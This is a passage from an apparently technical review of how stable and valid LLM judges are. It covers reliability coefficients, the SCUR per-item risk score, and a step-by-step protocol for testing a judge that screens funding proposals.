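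No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on 6 of the 14 text criteria and Qwen3-30B on none. On images, every judge failed because C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, even though marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96. The judges' image scores also had almost no correlation with human scores. A judge with high marginal reliability can therefore still be unstable under small edits or give wrong scores.

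C_V also misses uniform shifts in scores. If a typo lowered every grade by one point, the same texts would still share a grade, so C_V would be 0 even though every score had changed. The shift would appear in the model's thresholds. A tester should also count how many scores changed, as in an ordinary paraphrase test.

Choi and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions make judges more stable and that asking for reasoning helps further, but asking for reasoning didn't help every judge. When they added a request for reasoning to the detailed prompt for scoring dialogues, GPT-4o-mini became less stable, and its C_V rose on all five criteria. Changing the scale had a clearer effect. On three dialogue criteria, marginal reliability was between 0.57 and 0.87 with a three-point scale and at least 0.90 with a five-point scale. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

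Their method works only for grades, not for pairwise choices, and covers only superficial edits to the prompt. They treat a fully reworded prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test.

### Coefficients that describe the test set

Choi and colleagues take a marginal reliability below 0.70 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to be a judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that reliability also depends on how varied the scored texts are. Choi and colleagues' own results support this objection. All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 on the yes-or-no question of whether a dialogue was understandable, though most easily exceeded 0.70 on other criteria. Adding two points to the scale also shouldn't make a real lack of capability disappear.

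The same problem would arise in the worked example if the tester replaced the essays with a more uniform set. The item variance might drop from 0.60 to 0.15, which would lower the dependability of one call from 0.60 to 0.15/0.55 = 0.27, although the judge's typical error would still be 0.63 points. Reporting the error in points along with the ratio is safer.

Zhu tested three older statistics that need neither repeats nor human labels. He built 210 short answers to science questions, each from a checklist of ten claims, so he knew which claims each answer contained. For example, one answer about refrigerators included five of its ten claims, but the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also credited it with a sixth, about an expansion valve the answer never mentioned. The judge returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the claims.

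The first statistic, KR-20, measures whether answers that satisfy one line of a checklist tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so the 0.522 is not a measure of the judge's reliability. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in the number of claims they contained. If every answer has about the same chance of containing each claim, the totals vary only by luck, and even a perfect judge gets a KR-20 near zero.

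Repeated mistakes can raise KR-20, because a judge that scores the same answer too high on several claims makes those claims look related. Zhu estimates that scattered errors would have lowered the value to 0.470. The near-tie between 0.522 and 0.523 is therefore partly a coincidence, and because the usable answers come from only 13 questions, a real difference of 0.05 is possible.

The second statistic, Φ(λ), is a version of dependability for a pass mark. It lies between 0 and 1, so readers may mistake it for the chance of a correct decision. With a pass mark of five claims, the judge made the correct pass-or-fail decision on 92.8% of the answers, but Φ(λ) was 0.600. Calculated from the correct verdicts, Φ(λ) was 0.543. Φ(λ) compares squared distances from the pass mark, so it is low when many answers lie close to the pass mark, even if the judge decides well.

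Livingston–Lewis accuracy, the third measure, treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set and estimates the probability that an answer would deserve the same result on the whole set. At the same pass mark, it was 0.812 for the judge and only 0.781 for the correct verdicts. It helps assess whether ten claims are enough, but it doesn't measure how often the judge applies those claims correctly.

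Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels as well, to see what a perfect judge would get on the same test set. He also recommends reporting how often the judge accepts missing claims and how often it rejects claims that are present. Haiku's rates were 10.4% and 0.1%, which clearly show that it is too generous. His test used one judge and an artificial task in which the answers repeated the claims word for word, so the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary grading, but his argument about the statistics doesn't depend on them.

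A team without labels can still measure the effect of wording. Zhu proposes having the judge score the same answers under three phrasings, but his simulations show that three phrasings give only a very rough estimate of how much the judge's overall harshness varies with wording. When the true variance between phrasings was about 0.18, the estimates from 200 simulated studies had a standard deviation of 0.18. If the effects are normally distributed and there is little other noise, the relative error with n phrasings is roughly √(2/(n − 1)), so using nine phrasings instead of three would only halve it. The item-by-wording variance is easier to estimate because every item contributes information about it.

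### Averages and single items

Suppose a judge repeats its verdict 95% of the time on 100 proposals. Every proposal might have a 5% chance of a changed verdict, or the judge might be perfectly stable on 90 proposals and have a 50% chance of changing its verdict on each of the other ten. The two cases are nearly the same for ranking models, but the second is much worse for the ten applicants affected.

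A crossed design with five wordings, two orders and two repeats gives 20 verdicts per item, so the tester can list the items on which the verdicts split. Even 20 identical verdicts are compatible with a true dissent rate of up to about 14%, and the uncertainty is larger if verdicts under the same wording tend to match.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk for a single item from the verdicts of a panel of judges, without human labels. They first fit a model to part of the data that separates the panel's preference on each item from each judge's habits and from the effects of changing the order or the rubric. To predict a judge's verdict on an item, they use only the other judges' verdicts on it. The method then calculates three warning signs:

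- **Ambiguity (U):** the panel's estimated preference is close to even.
- **Mismatch (C):** individual judges are unsure, or confidently contradict what the rest of the panel implies.
- **Sensitivity (S):** the model predicts that a change of order or rubric would shift the preference.

Each sign becomes a percentile, so that 0.84 means a higher value than 84% of a reference set. The risk score, called SCUR, is

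SCUR = 1 − [(1 − U)(1 − C)(1 − S)]^(1/3)

For one item from LLMBar, the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a score of 0.794. The panel had voted 60% to 40% for the wrong answer.

The researchers compared the panel's majority verdicts with the benchmark labels, first on all test items and then on the half with the lowest risk. They did the same with four simpler measures, including how evenly the votes split.

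| Benchmark | Errors, all items | Safest half by vote split | Safest half by best simpler measure | Safest half by SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 25.2% | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 31.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 19.7% | 17.0% | 16.0% |

SCUR did best on all five benchmarks, though its lead over the best simpler measure was small and the LLMEval² result rests on only 40 test items per trial. But the best simpler measure differed between benchmarks, so a team without labels wouldn't know which to choose. On Chatbot Arena, almost a fifth of the verdicts rated "safe" because of their low risk scores still contradicted the human vote.

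Ba and colleagues also looked at items on which at least 80% of the judges agreed, and on average SCUR again separated right from wrong verdicts best. On one Chatbot Arena item, all the judges chose A and the human chose B. The vote split showed no sign of a wrong verdict, but SCUR was 0.967 because S was almost at its maximum.

That S value is a prediction, not a direct measurement, of how much this item's verdicts changed. The model has no term corresponding to the 0.15 in the worked example, which would account for an item that reacts unusually to a change of order or rubric. Two items with the same estimated preferences therefore get the same S, even if only one of them flips when the order changes. A tester who already has verdicts in both orders should also check the flips directly.

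### A protocol

The steps below use the example of a funder that wants an AI judge to reject proposals scoring below 7.

1. **Define the decision.** The funder needs to know how often a proposal would land on the other side of 7. A foundation that funds the top ten needs a stable ranking instead, and a leaderboard needs stable averages for each system.
2. **Choose the items.** Draw one set at random from real proposals, to estimate how often decisions change in normal use. Add a separate set of borderline proposals and report it separately, because mixing the two would exaggerate the overall rate. Get human labels for at least some of both.
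3. **Set the tolerated error before seeing any results.** Suppose the funder accepts reversals on 5% of ordinary proposals. If each proposal supplies one comparison between two randomly chosen set-ups, 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% requires no reversals among 59 proposals, or at most one among 93. For borderline proposals, it makes more sense to decide when a person will take over.
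4. **Run a small crossed pilot.** Use several equivalent wordings, fresh sessions and sessions with earlier work, at least two repeats and, for pairs, both orders. Calculate the variances and spend the remaining calls on the largest source of error.
5. **Randomise and record.** Shuffle the calls so that no wording or session falls mostly on one day, when a model update could pass for its effect. Switch off caching, log the model version and settings, and keep some items as an anchor set for later versions.
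6. **Resample by item.** To calculate a confidence interval, draw whole items at random with replacement, keep all the calls for each, and recalculate the result many times. If several items answer the same question, draw whole questions.
7. **Report stability beside validity.** Give the reversal rate, the variances, the list of unstable items and the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proposals. Include tests that the verdict changes when the quality does.

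Resampling matters because calls about the same proposal aren't independent. If a test makes 60 calls about each of 40 proposals and 10% of the 2,400 calls produce a reversal, treating the calls as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. If all 60 calls about each proposal give the same result, the real standard error is 4.7 points.

The report should also include unusable replies. With a pass mark of five, Zhu's judge decided correctly on 92.8% of the answers it scored, but counting its 30 unusable replies as errors lowers the figure to 79.5%.

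A funder can also use the pilot to identify which proposals need a human decision. In the worked example, one call in each of five wordings gives a typical error of 0.32 points, including the variance of 0.10 for harshness. A funder that wants a margin of two typical errors would send every proposal averaging between about 6.4 and 7.6 to a person. This margin protects only against unstable scores, so the funder still has to compare the clear rejections with human labels.

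### Comparison with a five-step protocol

Norman and colleagues propose a shorter check, the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. A team using it reports chance-corrected agreement with people, tests both orders, repeats the evaluation at least three times, uses at least two benchmarks, and checks for position bias whenever repeat agreement is very high.

| Source of variation | Norman and colleagues | Protocol above |
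|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Three or more runs at temperature 0 | Two or more, at the settings used in practice |
| Order | Both orders | Both orders |
| Wording | Not tested | Several equivalent wordings |
| Sessions | Not tested | Fresh sessions and sessions with earlier work |
| Versions | Not tested | Anchor set, re-scored after updates |
| Agreement with people | Two contrasting benchmarks | Error rates on the team's own items |

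A judge could therefore pass all five steps and still change its verdict when someone rephrases the rubric, when it has just graded forty other essays, or when the provider updates the model. Norman and colleagues acknowledge part of this and call for studies over longer periods and for separating the variance due to runs, items and orders.

Their check is much cheaper to run, and its two contrasting benchmarks help a team with no labels of its own choose between judges. Such a team could start with the five steps, then test two wordings of its rubric on its own items, sending each wording twice. This takes four calls per item, or eight per pair if pairs are judged in both orders, and needs no human labels.
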